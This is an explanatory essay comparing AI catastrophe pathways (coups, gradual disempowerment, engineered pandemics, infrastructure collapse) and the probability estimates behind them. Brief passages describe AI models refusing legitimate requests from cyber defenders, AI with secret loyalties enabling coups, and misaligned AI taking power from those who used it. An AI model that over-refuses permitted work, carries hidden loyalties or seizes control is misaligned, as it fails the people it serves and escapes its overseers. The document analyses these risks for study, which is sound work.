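Before a pandemic, a chatbot developer might block suspicious requests, or a DNA supplier might notice an alarming order. But an attacker who used a downloaded model would avoid the developer's checks, and one who already had the materials would not need the supplier. The first successful attack could also be the catastrophic one, because a contagious disease can spread from a single release. Years without an attack are only weak evidence that the risk is low, because even with an annual risk of 14 percent, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 20 years without one.

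Infrastructure operators get more practice because small outages and break-ins are common. These incidents show which equipment is weak and whether staff can run it by hand. But hackers preparing for a war try not to cause outages, and a fault in shared software may have no effect until it stops every system at once.

### Can people deal with problems as they appear?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later. With a coup or an AI takeover, it may be too late to respond by the time the danger is obvious, and powerful people or AI systems would resist. With gradual disempowerment, people would have time to see what was going wrong and better AI to help them fix it. They would also all have a strong reason to stop it if it threatened everyone.

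People would have to respond using the influence they were losing. Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* complained that Davidson had examined economic losses separately from the political and cultural losses that could make them worse. Another comment compared humanity's future to old age, when people often lose their jobs and influence long before they die.

A slow process can still have an early deadline for reversing it. As an invented example, suppose voters start with 100 units of influence and lose 10 percent of it each year. Reversing the damage would take 30 units at first, but that amount grows by 10 percent a year as more institutions come to depend on AI. After three years voters have 73 units and need 40, so they can still fix the problem. After about six years they no longer can. If they notice in year eight, they have 43 units and need 64, even though nothing sudden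 has happened.

Better AI might delay that deadline by helping people notice the problem sooner and cooperate. Davidson thinks leaders with truthful AI advisers would see the danger coming. One participant in the discussion pointed out that leaders already choose bad advisers. Another granted that AI advisers might fail to warn people about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been. Even leaders who understood the problem might not agree on a solution, because they would have to divide the benefits of cooperation, and there is no obviously correct way to divide them.

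Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing the government to approve new payments every year. Voters could demand this while politicians still needed their work and taxes, but they might have little chance of getting it afterwards.

Davidson's advice is sensible for problems that people can still fix after they notice them. It is much riskier for the means of fixing problems, such as elections that change policy, control of the armed forces, and enough trained people to run essential services without AI. These need protection before anyone can be sure they are in danger.

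The table compares the four pathways. The times are rough estimates, and a catastrophe could take much longer to become permanent than to cause its first serious harm.

| Pathway | AI capability required | Time from start to harm | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Enough to replace soldiers and officials, or to put one group far ahead; much less for an elected leader to begin | About a day for a coup, years for an elected leader | Visible if leaders openly demand obedience; possibly none for a secret loyalty |
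| Gradual disempowerment | Enough to do most jobs as well and as cheaply as people | Years to decades | Many early signs, which people may ignore while they prosper |
| Engineered pandemic | Enough to help novices make a known pathogen, which developers already treat as possible, or to help experts make a worse one | Weeks to months after release | Perhaps a suspicious order or request beforehand; otherwise only the first cases |
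| Infrastructure collapse | Enough to break into and damage many industrial systems; none for an ordinary software fault | Seconds to hours for the outage, weeks for widespread hunger | Frequent small failures, but possibly nothing before a coordinated attack |

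## How do the pathways worsen or restrain one another?

A disaster on one pathway can make a disaster on another more likely. For example, a parliament might give the president emergency powers in response to a pandemic, and the president might then keep them. Some links of this kind have already been observed, at least on a small scale. Others are inferred by analogy, and the rest are speculative.

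| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A pandemic or blackout gives leaders emergency powers | Observed |
| Leaders use AI to make those powers permanent | Speculative |
| Workers and soldiers can no longer refuse once AI has replaced them | Analogy with states that live on oil money |
| Dependence on a few AI suppliers makes many systems fail together | Analogy with ordinary software |
| Dependence on a few AI suppliers makes it easier to seize power | Speculative |
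| A group that takes power with AI loses it to misaligned AI | Speculative |
| An accident or worrying test result makes AI developers more careful | Observed |

Leaders sometimes keep emergency powers or take them back after giving them up. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament ended the arrangement in June, but the government declared a new emergency in November. The Nazis never restored the civil liberties they suspended after the Reichstag fire of 1933. Kasirzadeh cites David Lyon's research on how surveillance during the pandemic sped up the spread of AI monitoring.

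A long blackout would make it harder to set up an AI-run dictatorship, because the machines would need electricity and working networks. A pandemic could instead help a coup and speed up gradual disempowerment. Machines don't fall ill, so an army or company short of staff would have a good reason to buy more of them, and people might not get their old jobs back afterwards.

Gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier, since a plotter would not need to win over soldiers and officials whom machines had already replaced. The closest comparison is the resource curse, in which a government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes can become less accountable to its citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a similar change if they are in place before it starts.

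If most ministries and armies used one company's AI, a fault could stop them all, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted airlines and hospitals. Someone who had built a secret loyalty into the AI could cause such a failure deliberately and choose when it happened. Some safety measures would add to this danger, because a company that can shut down a misbehaving model everywhere within minutes can also cut off every hospital that relies on it.

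People who used AI to seize power might then lose it to the AI. They would have trouble checking whether the AI was trustworthy, because most people who could help would oppose the plot. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that concentrated power may be easier to capture, because a single strike can take so much of it. He mentions that some people use this to explain why the Spanish had more difficulty conquering North America than South America, where power was more concentrated.

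A successful coup could make an AI takeover less likely. If the AI handed over power and kept obeying, that would be some evidence that it was aligned. The new ruler might also stop domestic companies from racing each other to build more capable AI, though a race with other countries could continue.

### Two models of combined harm

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, and hackers can get in through people's mirrors and refrigerators. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.

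Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and people riot. Order is harder to restore because years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In the scenario, fake videos could make the blackout much harder to recover from. This is easy to miss on a list of separate risks, where the videos would look like a minor problem and the blackout would look equally bad whatever else was happening.

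A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If the scenario needed six unrelated steps, each with a 50 percent chance, the chance of all six happening would be about 1.6 percent. Kasirzadeh argues that the steps are related. If each had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be about 26 percent. She does not estimate how strongly the steps are related, and suggests using computer simulations to study this.

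Bales calls his model a polycrisis, meaning a set of harms that do much more damage together than separately. Suppose a pandemic alone would kill a million people and a blackout alone would kill another million, but both at once would kill five million because hospitals would have no power. The interaction would account for three million of those deaths.

He discusses seven kinds of harm from AI, including cyberattacks, disinformation and lower wages. There are 21 possible pairs of these, but Bales concentrates on a more general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

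- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that makes it harder to govern.
- Frequent emergencies could exhaust people and institutions, as when COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to solve the problems.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

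A society with these weaknesses might let a small group gain extreme power, or let AI take over most decisions because anyone who refused would fall behind. It might also fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthier society could have prevented. Bales notes that a very strong state could even replace a weak one if disorder allowed a coup and the new rulers used AI to control the country.

Bales explains better than Kasirzadeh why the damage might last. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that survivors might recover from, while his ends with a group or AI systems in control and able to prevent recovery. But he deliberately focuses on interactions that make things worse, and claims only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study.

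### What could break the chain?

The perfect storm would be much less dangerous if engineers restored the power quickly. Spain's grid recovered within 16 hours in 2025, which left little time for the blackout to cause a financial crash or a war.

The time between disasters also matters. Suppose a society has 100 units of capacity to cope, each disaster uses up 20, and the society can rebuild 5 a year. If a disaster happens every five years, the society recovers fully each time. If one happens every two years, it has nothing left after the ninth, 16 years after the first. Preventing some disasters would help, and so would recovering faster.

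Resistance could help or make matters worse. Workers who strike early enough might win a tax on AI profits, which would reduce the inequality that Bales worries about. But he also cites the argument that high inequality shuts many ambitious people out of the elite, and that some of them lead popular revolts. A revolt might bring reform, or it might give a general an excuse to take over. People are more likely to get reform peacefully if elections can still change policy.

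A small scare might prevent a larger disaster. Bales accepts that dramatic AI accidents could lead to careful regulation. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, OpenAI paused some internal work and tightened security after it saw early signs of how well GPT-6 Astra could hack. This response was much weaker than a law would have been, since OpenAI began releasing the model about a month later.

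### The case for watching everyone

Surveillance is the most direct way to stop people from misusing technology, but it would also give enormous power to whoever controls it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

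Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use it even if they expected to die, so threats of punishment would not stop them. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in some major way. Today, governments cannot reliably stop every small group from causing harm or cooperate to solve global problems. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

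He doubts that making people less violent would help much, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If 1,000 people were willing to attack, halving that to 500 would reduce the risk by only about 10 percent.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might work better. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials can send the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global output. Governments would have to build the system in advance, because they might have only hours or days to act after someone published a dangerous discovery, but they could leave it mostly unused until then.

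Bostrom accepts that such a system could help a despot put down a rebellion or let an intolerant majority control how everyone lives. He also wants stronger global governance, but worries that political progress might end for good if an extreme group captured a world government. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

Surveillance that prevents devastating disasters could still increase existential risk if it makes permanent tyranny more likely. Bostrom counts a disaster as devastating if it kills at least 15 percent of humanity or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade, and people could probably recover from either. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance of such a disaster this century and one in 50 of these disasters would cause a permanent loss, which makes the chance of a permanent loss 0.4 percent. If surveillance prevented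 all of these disasters but added a 1 percent chance of permanent tyranny, it would save a huge number of lives but raise the chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.4 to 1 percent.

Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises many of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how real people behave. Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that doubling the number of willing attackers might increase the risk only slightly, so surveillance that caught nearly all of them could still be worthwhile despite this effect.

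Ćirković also suggests mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the catastrophically dangerous ones and avoid developing them. The map would also help attackers. Bostrom describes a similar problem for a physicist who discovers an easy way to make a bomb and wants colleagues to stop publishing. The physicist can persuade them only by explaining the danger, which spreads the secret.

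In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance. Most novices in the laboratory trial failed with or without AI, so biology is not yet as easy as Bostrom's imaginary bomb. This weakens the case for watching everyone now, but that case might strengthen if automated laboratories removed the need for skill.

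Surveillance can also be narrower. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, so that people would not have their own machines for making it. This would make a pandemic harder to start, and nobody would have to wear a camera, but it would not help against dangers that need no special supplies.

### Who gets to use Astra?

Restricting access to AI models is much less intrusive than watching everyone, but it also leaves more power with a few people. For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical because of its hacking abilities, and planned to release the model widely but limit its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI would not name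 the companies.

The restriction gives defenders of important systems a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same tools, but it can also get in their way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading AI models were refusing requests from many defenders. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* says OpenAI designed the model to refuse fewer risky requests from partners in its Daybreak programme.

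The programme has since moved to a newer, Astra-based model, which OpenAI launched for security researchers on 5 November, about two months after announcing the limits on Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set.

Training a model to stay within its limits makes it less likely to attack a stranger's computer by accident. But the user sets those limits, so this training does little to stop a government agency that wants to break into its opponents' computers. OpenAI has other safeguards against misuse, but it also decides which customers to trust and hopes to make a lot of money from them. Outsiders cannot judge those decisions if they do not know who the customers are.

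### What happens when everyone can download it?

Restrictions on a model matter less once anyone can download a similar one. If open-weight models are only four months behind closed ones, the low end of the AI Security Institute's range, a model as good at hacking as Astra was in September could be available to everyone in January 2027. The gap may be larger for some tasks, such as planning attacks on infrastructure. In Frenos's tests of that task, the best open-weight model did far worse than the best closed ones.

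A software company can fix many flaws in the four months it takes open-weight models to catch up with today's best models, but not every water utility can replace its old controllers in that time. If AI progress doubled in speed and the gap stayed at four months, open-weight models would be behind by what is now eight months of progress. That would give defenders a bigger advantage over attackers, but it would also give the companies with the best models a bigger advantage over everyone else.

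Open-weight models spread the ability to do harm more widely than they spread power. An attacker might need only one copy, while a court or newspaper keeping up with a government's AI might need thousands of copies and the computers to run them. Even so, a supplier cannot cut off a hospital that runs its own copy, and independent researchers can examine the model for hidden loyalties. If many hospitals run the same model, however, the same fault could affect them all.

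### Can one arrangement protect against both dangers?

A company could give its best models to several independent institutions, such as courts, legislatures, universities and rival security companies. They could then check on the government or the company, and the general public would still not have the most dangerous tools. But every extra copy of a model gives thieves another chance to steal it. If each institution had a 2 percent chance of losing its copy to theft in a year, ten institutions would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one theft. The company could reduce this danger by keeping the model on its own computers and giving the institutions access to it there, but then it could cut off any institution that caused it trouble.

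Outside auditors could check an AI for secret loyalties and for signs of harmful aims of its own, so the same inspection could help prevent both a coup and an AI takeover. They could also check who had access to a restricted model and what they used it for. But auditors can only report what they find, and a company may black out the most important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's study. A president worried about a coup might also fill the inspection team with allies, which could make it easier for the president to stage one.

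Kasirzadeh suggests combining a central body that oversees the most advanced AI with separate bodies that watch particular parts of society and share what they learn. This could reveal how small problems in banking, energy and politics were adding up. Anyone who wanted power would still be tempted to take control of the central body, and the smaller ones might lack the authority to act on a warning.

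Some defences don't depend on anyone controlling AI. DNA suppliers can check orders, hospitals can stockpile respirators, and utilities can train staff to run equipment by hand. Bostrom recommends developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology. These defences would make it safer to give more people access to AI, and they would weaken the argument for emergency powers by making emergencies shorter and less common. But they take years to put in place and wouldn't stop an army of obedient machines.

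## How likely is each, and can the estimates be compared?

Forecasters have made many probability estimates for engineered pandemics and a few for AI-enabled coups, but very few for gradual disempowerment or infrastructure collapse. Most of these estimates are for events far smaller than an existential catastrophe, so they are easy to mistake for estimates of existential risk.

### Engineered pandemics

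In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and a 1 in 10 chance that misaligned AI would. Both figures were his own rough judgements, and he made them before chatbots could help people work out why an experiment had failed.

In a tournament from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Bridget Williams and the institute later compared the groups' median estimates of the chance that disease would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The biorisk experts' median was 1.01 percent, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012 percent. Both figures cover natural diseases as well as engineered ones.

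Neither group is an obvious authority. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the institute had recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-run questions, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results mainly reflect views formed before modern AI.

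In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a smaller event much closer in time, a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

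OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, though most respondents thought AI would not do so until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers put the present risk at about 1.5 percent a year. But the experts were guessing how much a high test score would help a real attacker, and the later laboratory trial found that novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it.

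The institute also asked respondents to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert then put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if governments required the most advanced models to stay closed, developers protected those models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The 0.4 percent estimate is for a world with better defenses than the present one, in which anyone can download models only months behind the best.

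The experts estimated a slightly lower risk if half of all non-experts could make a virus than if a model got a high test score, even though the first should be far more dangerous. Their figures are probably no more precise than "somewhere around 1 percent."

### A model that turns test results into risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to show where such a number might come from. He modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups who use a virus to start an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

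1. how many people there are with each level of scientific training
2. what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
3. how likely the authorities are to stop them
4. what share would try in a given year
5. how often an attack would start an epidemic
6. how many people the epidemic would kill

About 20 million people in the model have a bachelor's degree in science or a related subject, and 1 percent of them, or 200,000, could make a virus without AI. Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share to 11 percent, or 2.2 million people, and also helps with planning an attack. These changes raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

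The number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold in the model, but the risk grows only about sevenfold. This is because Righetti thinks specialists with doctorates are more likely to try than other graduates, and most of the people who gain the ability through AI are not specialists.

The results are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent interval for the risk with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.6 percent. The model leaves out states and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax. Its main advantage over a survey is that people can see which of its six inputs they disagree about. However, Righetti notes that experts have used similar models of nuclear terrorism and still reached vastly different conclusions.

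Righetti would take AI to have become this dangerous if a randomised trial showed that it enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make influenza virus. The laboratory trial described earlier is the closest anyone has come to running one. A rough 95 percent interval for AI's effect on success at that trial's core tasks runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. So mid-2025 models had probably not reached the threshold at which Righetti's higher figure applies. Nobody knows whether the models of late 2026 have reached it.

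### What an annual risk adds up to

Ord's figure covers a century and Righetti's covers a year, so comparing them requires converting one to the other's time span. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Annual risk | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 8.6% | 26% |
| 0.4% | 11% | 33% |
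| 1.0% | 26% | 63% |
| 1.5% | 36% | 78% |

Simply multiplying 1.5 percent by 30 would give 45 percent, which is too high because it counts a future with two epidemics twice.

The experts were forecasting only 2028, and the risk is unlikely to stay the same for decades. If the risk were 1.5 percent a year for five years and safeguards then cut it to 0.4 percent, the total over 30 years would be about 16 percent, less than half the 36 percent in the table. The total would be higher than 36 percent if AI kept improving and the safeguards did not.

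### From an epidemic to extinction

The 36 percent estimate is for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is alarming but far less severe than an existential catastrophe. Such an epidemic would kill about one person in 80,000. COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people, 70 times the threshold. Even 10 million deaths, the top of Righetti's range for a single epidemic, would be about one person in 800.

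To turn the probability of such an epidemic into a probability of existential catastrophe, a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely the epidemic would be to kill everyone or leave too few survivors to recover. None of the 2025 figures includes this estimate.

Comparing the two sets of forecasts gives a rough idea of how likely people think such an epidemic is to end in extinction. At 0.3 percent a year, the chance of at least one human-caused epidemic of this size between 2022 and 2100 is about 21 percent. If we ignore natural diseases, the biorisk experts' 1.01 percent chance of extinction then implies that about 1 in 20 futures with such an epidemic ends in extinction. The superforecasters' 0.012 percent implies about 1 in 1,700.

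This calculation mixes answers from different people, but the tournament's results support the same conclusion. Williams reports that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, but disagreed much more about the overall risk. She suggests that some may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. The experts may also have been thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

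So the superforecasters and the experts seem to agree roughly on how often people will start an epidemic, but disagree about how bad it could get. Laboratory trials and virology tests can't settle that disagreement, because they only provide evidence about how often people will start one. Infecting every isolated community would be difficult, which favours the superforecasters' estimate if the attacker releases one virus and stops. The experts' figure is easier to defend if the attacker uses several pathogens, or if someone hunts down the survivors.

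### Power concentration

Davidson has estimated about a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025). At a constant rate, this would be 0.35 percent a year, almost the same as the experts' starting figure for an epidemic. But the danger of a coup is concentrated in certain periods, so an annual average is a poor estimate of the risk in any particular year.

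The estimate is one researcher's judgement about the danger he studies. He supports it partly with history, telling 80,000 Hours that democracy has been more the exception than the rule. It is hard to decide which history to count. Coups have been so common worldwide since 1950 that another somewhere in the next 30 years is almost certain, but the United States has had no successful national coup in about 250 years.

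A simple statistical rule for events that have never happened starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. Applied to 250 years without a coup in the United States, it gives about an 11 percent chance of one in the next 30 years, even without AI. The rule tends to give high estimates for unprecedented events, and someone who started with more confidence in American institutions would get a much lower figure from the same record. Davidson's 10 percent is therefore a reasonable guess, but the historical record is not enough to establish it.

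A coup estimate also has to be multiplied by a further probability, because a coup is existential only if the new rulers gain control of the world and keep it. If one AI-enabled coup in five led to this, an assumption with no evidence behind it, Davidson's 10 percent would become 2 percent. Over the same 30 years, an annual risk of 1.5 percent gives a 36 percent chance of an epidemic. If 1 in 20 of those futures ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would be 1.8 percent, about the same as the coup figure. If 1 in 1,700 did, it would be 0.02 percent, about a hundredth of the coup figure. The ranking of the two pathways depends almost entirely on these further probabilities, which nobody has measured.

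The closest survey result on power concentration is about democracies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from May and June 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That would be very bad, but voters or rivals might still remove those governments.

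### Gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, in a world that has solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Besides pointing to truthful AI advisers, he argues that the few people in charge would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. At worst, a leader could sit out the competition in a bunker and later take control of whatever their AI had won.

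Davidson called these very rough notes after a couple of days' work, so the "ten times" figure shouldn't be relied on heavily. It also depends on how he defines the two pathways. If ordinary people slowly lose all their influence while a few hundred owners keep theirs, he counts that as power concentration. Someone who counted it as gradual disempowerment could agree with him about what will happen and still rank gradual disempowerment higher.

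David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is far more pessimistic. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, meaning a world where almost everything he values has been destroyed and whatever runs civilisation no longer aims at anything worthwhile. Wiblin asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total. He thought people would most likely lose some of their influence gradually, then lose the rest to misaligned AI or a faster takeover.

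Wiblin then asked what the figure would be if Duvenaud thought a future full of competing, intelligent machines was good. Duvenaud said it would be 5 to 10 percent, mostly for the chance that one dominant power would fix the wrong values in place. He expected the same events in both cases. Most of his 70 to 80 percent therefore reflects his judgement of whether such a future is good, and people who share his forecast may disagree with that judgement.

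Kulveit and colleagues called for research to measure how far disempowerment has gone, which is needed before anyone can make a good estimate of where it will end. Duvenaud told Wiblin that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are very hard to turn into questions with definite answers. One of his co-authors, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is working on an index that would try to do this. Duvenaud is helping to train a language model only on text from before about 1930. If the model can predict the headlines of 1940, the same method might produce more believable forecasts for 2035.

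### Infrastructure collapse

There appears to be no published estimate of how likely AI is to cause a worldwide loss of infrastructure that lasts for years. The nearest estimates, from the survey of May and June 2026, are for a much smaller event. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

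A blackout of a few days could kill 50 people, so the survey suggests that experts expect serious failures. It doesn't show how many of those failures repair crews would be unable to fix.

### Surveys that cover several pathways

Estimates for different pathways may be easier to compare if they all come from the same people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. Their average estimates were 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0 percent for power centralisation. Assuming that governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the averages were about 12 and 11 percent.

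The gap between 21 and 18 percent means little, because the 95 percent confidence intervals (15.1 to 27.5 and 12.1 to 24.8) mostly overlap. A bigger problem is that "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes. The severity scale, published by MIT FutureTech, puts more than a million deaths, the collapse of a continent's infrastructure, authoritarian lock-in and a financial loss of $100 billion on the same level. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could give the weapons and cyberattacks category a high estimate without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues accept that outcomes on the same level may not be equally bad, and suggest that lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths.

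The categories don't match the four pathways either. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines most of the engineered pandemic and infrastructure collapse pathways. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits under "power centralisation", and many people would say that unfair distribution has already begun.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used a stricter definition, the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gives such an AI-related catastrophe a 2 percent chance by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figure is 10 percent. But the institute did not ask how much of the risk comes from pandemics, war or AI takeover. The definition also counts only deaths, so it excludes a permanent coup or gradual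 disempowerment that kills nobody.

### Why the figures do not line up

| Source and date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 100 years | 3.3% |
| Tournament, biorisk experts (Williams), 2022 | Disease leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 1.01% |
| Tournament, superforecasters (Williams), 2022 | Disease leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 0.012% |
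| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | In 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Righetti, 2025 | Lone attacker or tiny group starts an epidemic | Each year | 0.15%, or about 1% with strong AI help |
| Davidson (The Cognitive Revolution), 2025 | AI-enabled coup | 30 years | About 10% |
| Duvenaud (interview with Wiblin), 2025 | Loss of almost everything he values, by any route | By 2100 | 70–80% |
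| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 survey | Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | By late 2030 | 21.0% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 survey | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | By late 2030 | 18.0% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | By 2050 | 62% |

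Ranking these estimates by the last column would put expensive accidents above human extinction. Converting them all to the same period would help a little, but they would still be estimates of different outcomes.

Some of the figures are also conditional. The 10 percent figure assumes rapid progress, so it is not an overall forecast. If rapid progress had a 30 percent chance and slow progress 70 percent, the figures for the two cases would combine to 4.4 percent. Davidson's "ten times less likely" assumes that alignment has been solved, so converting it into an overall probability requires an estimate of how likely that is.

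Adding the estimates together would be worse than ranking them, because the same event could count under several risks. A cyberattack, for example, might fall under weapons use, dangerous capabilities and a race between companies. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined risk, and they warn against reading the results in this way.

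Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine people said 1 percent and one said 91 percent, the average would be 10 percent and the median 1 percent. Averages therefore give much more weight to a worried minority, who might be right.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. People who think a danger is negligible rarely spend their careers on it, so experts on a risk tend to be people who already took it seriously. But they also know the most about it, so ignoring them to avoid their bias would mean losing their knowledge too. Superforecasters are a useful check, but they can also be wrong about AI. In the 2025 study, both superforecasters and experts expected the virology result years later than it happened.

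History can constrain some of the estimates more than others. The tournament's forecasters could look up past epidemics, and most often put the rate of diseases that kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year. That would mean a 20 to 24 percent chance by 2100, and most then lowered their estimates because medicine has improved. They had less historical evidence on biological weapons. Some counted only successful attacks, of which there were none for most of their questions, while others wanted to include failed attempts. There is no historical record of the gradual disempowerment of a whole species.

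Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy, because the same people answered about the same outcome. The 2025 experts may be wrong that the risk is 1.25 percent, but their belief that safeguards would cut it by about two-thirds doesn't depend on that exact figure. Respondents to the 2026 survey thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. These ratios are still opinions, but they aren't affected by the differences in definition that make most other comparisons unreliable.

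### Should a well-measured risk rank higher?

A poorly measured risk can be larger than a well measured one, so having the best numbers is not a reason to rank pandemics first. Suppose researchers are sure that one risk is 0.1 percent, while another is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 2 percent. The average for the second is about 1 percent, ten times the first.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, since anyone can make a neglected danger look important by inventing a high upper figure. Even honest guesses can mislead. If ten risks were equally likely and someone guessed the probability of each, the one that looked most likely would be the one they had overestimated most. Estimates of poorly measured risks have larger errors, so those risks will appear at both the top and the bottom of a ranking more often than they should.

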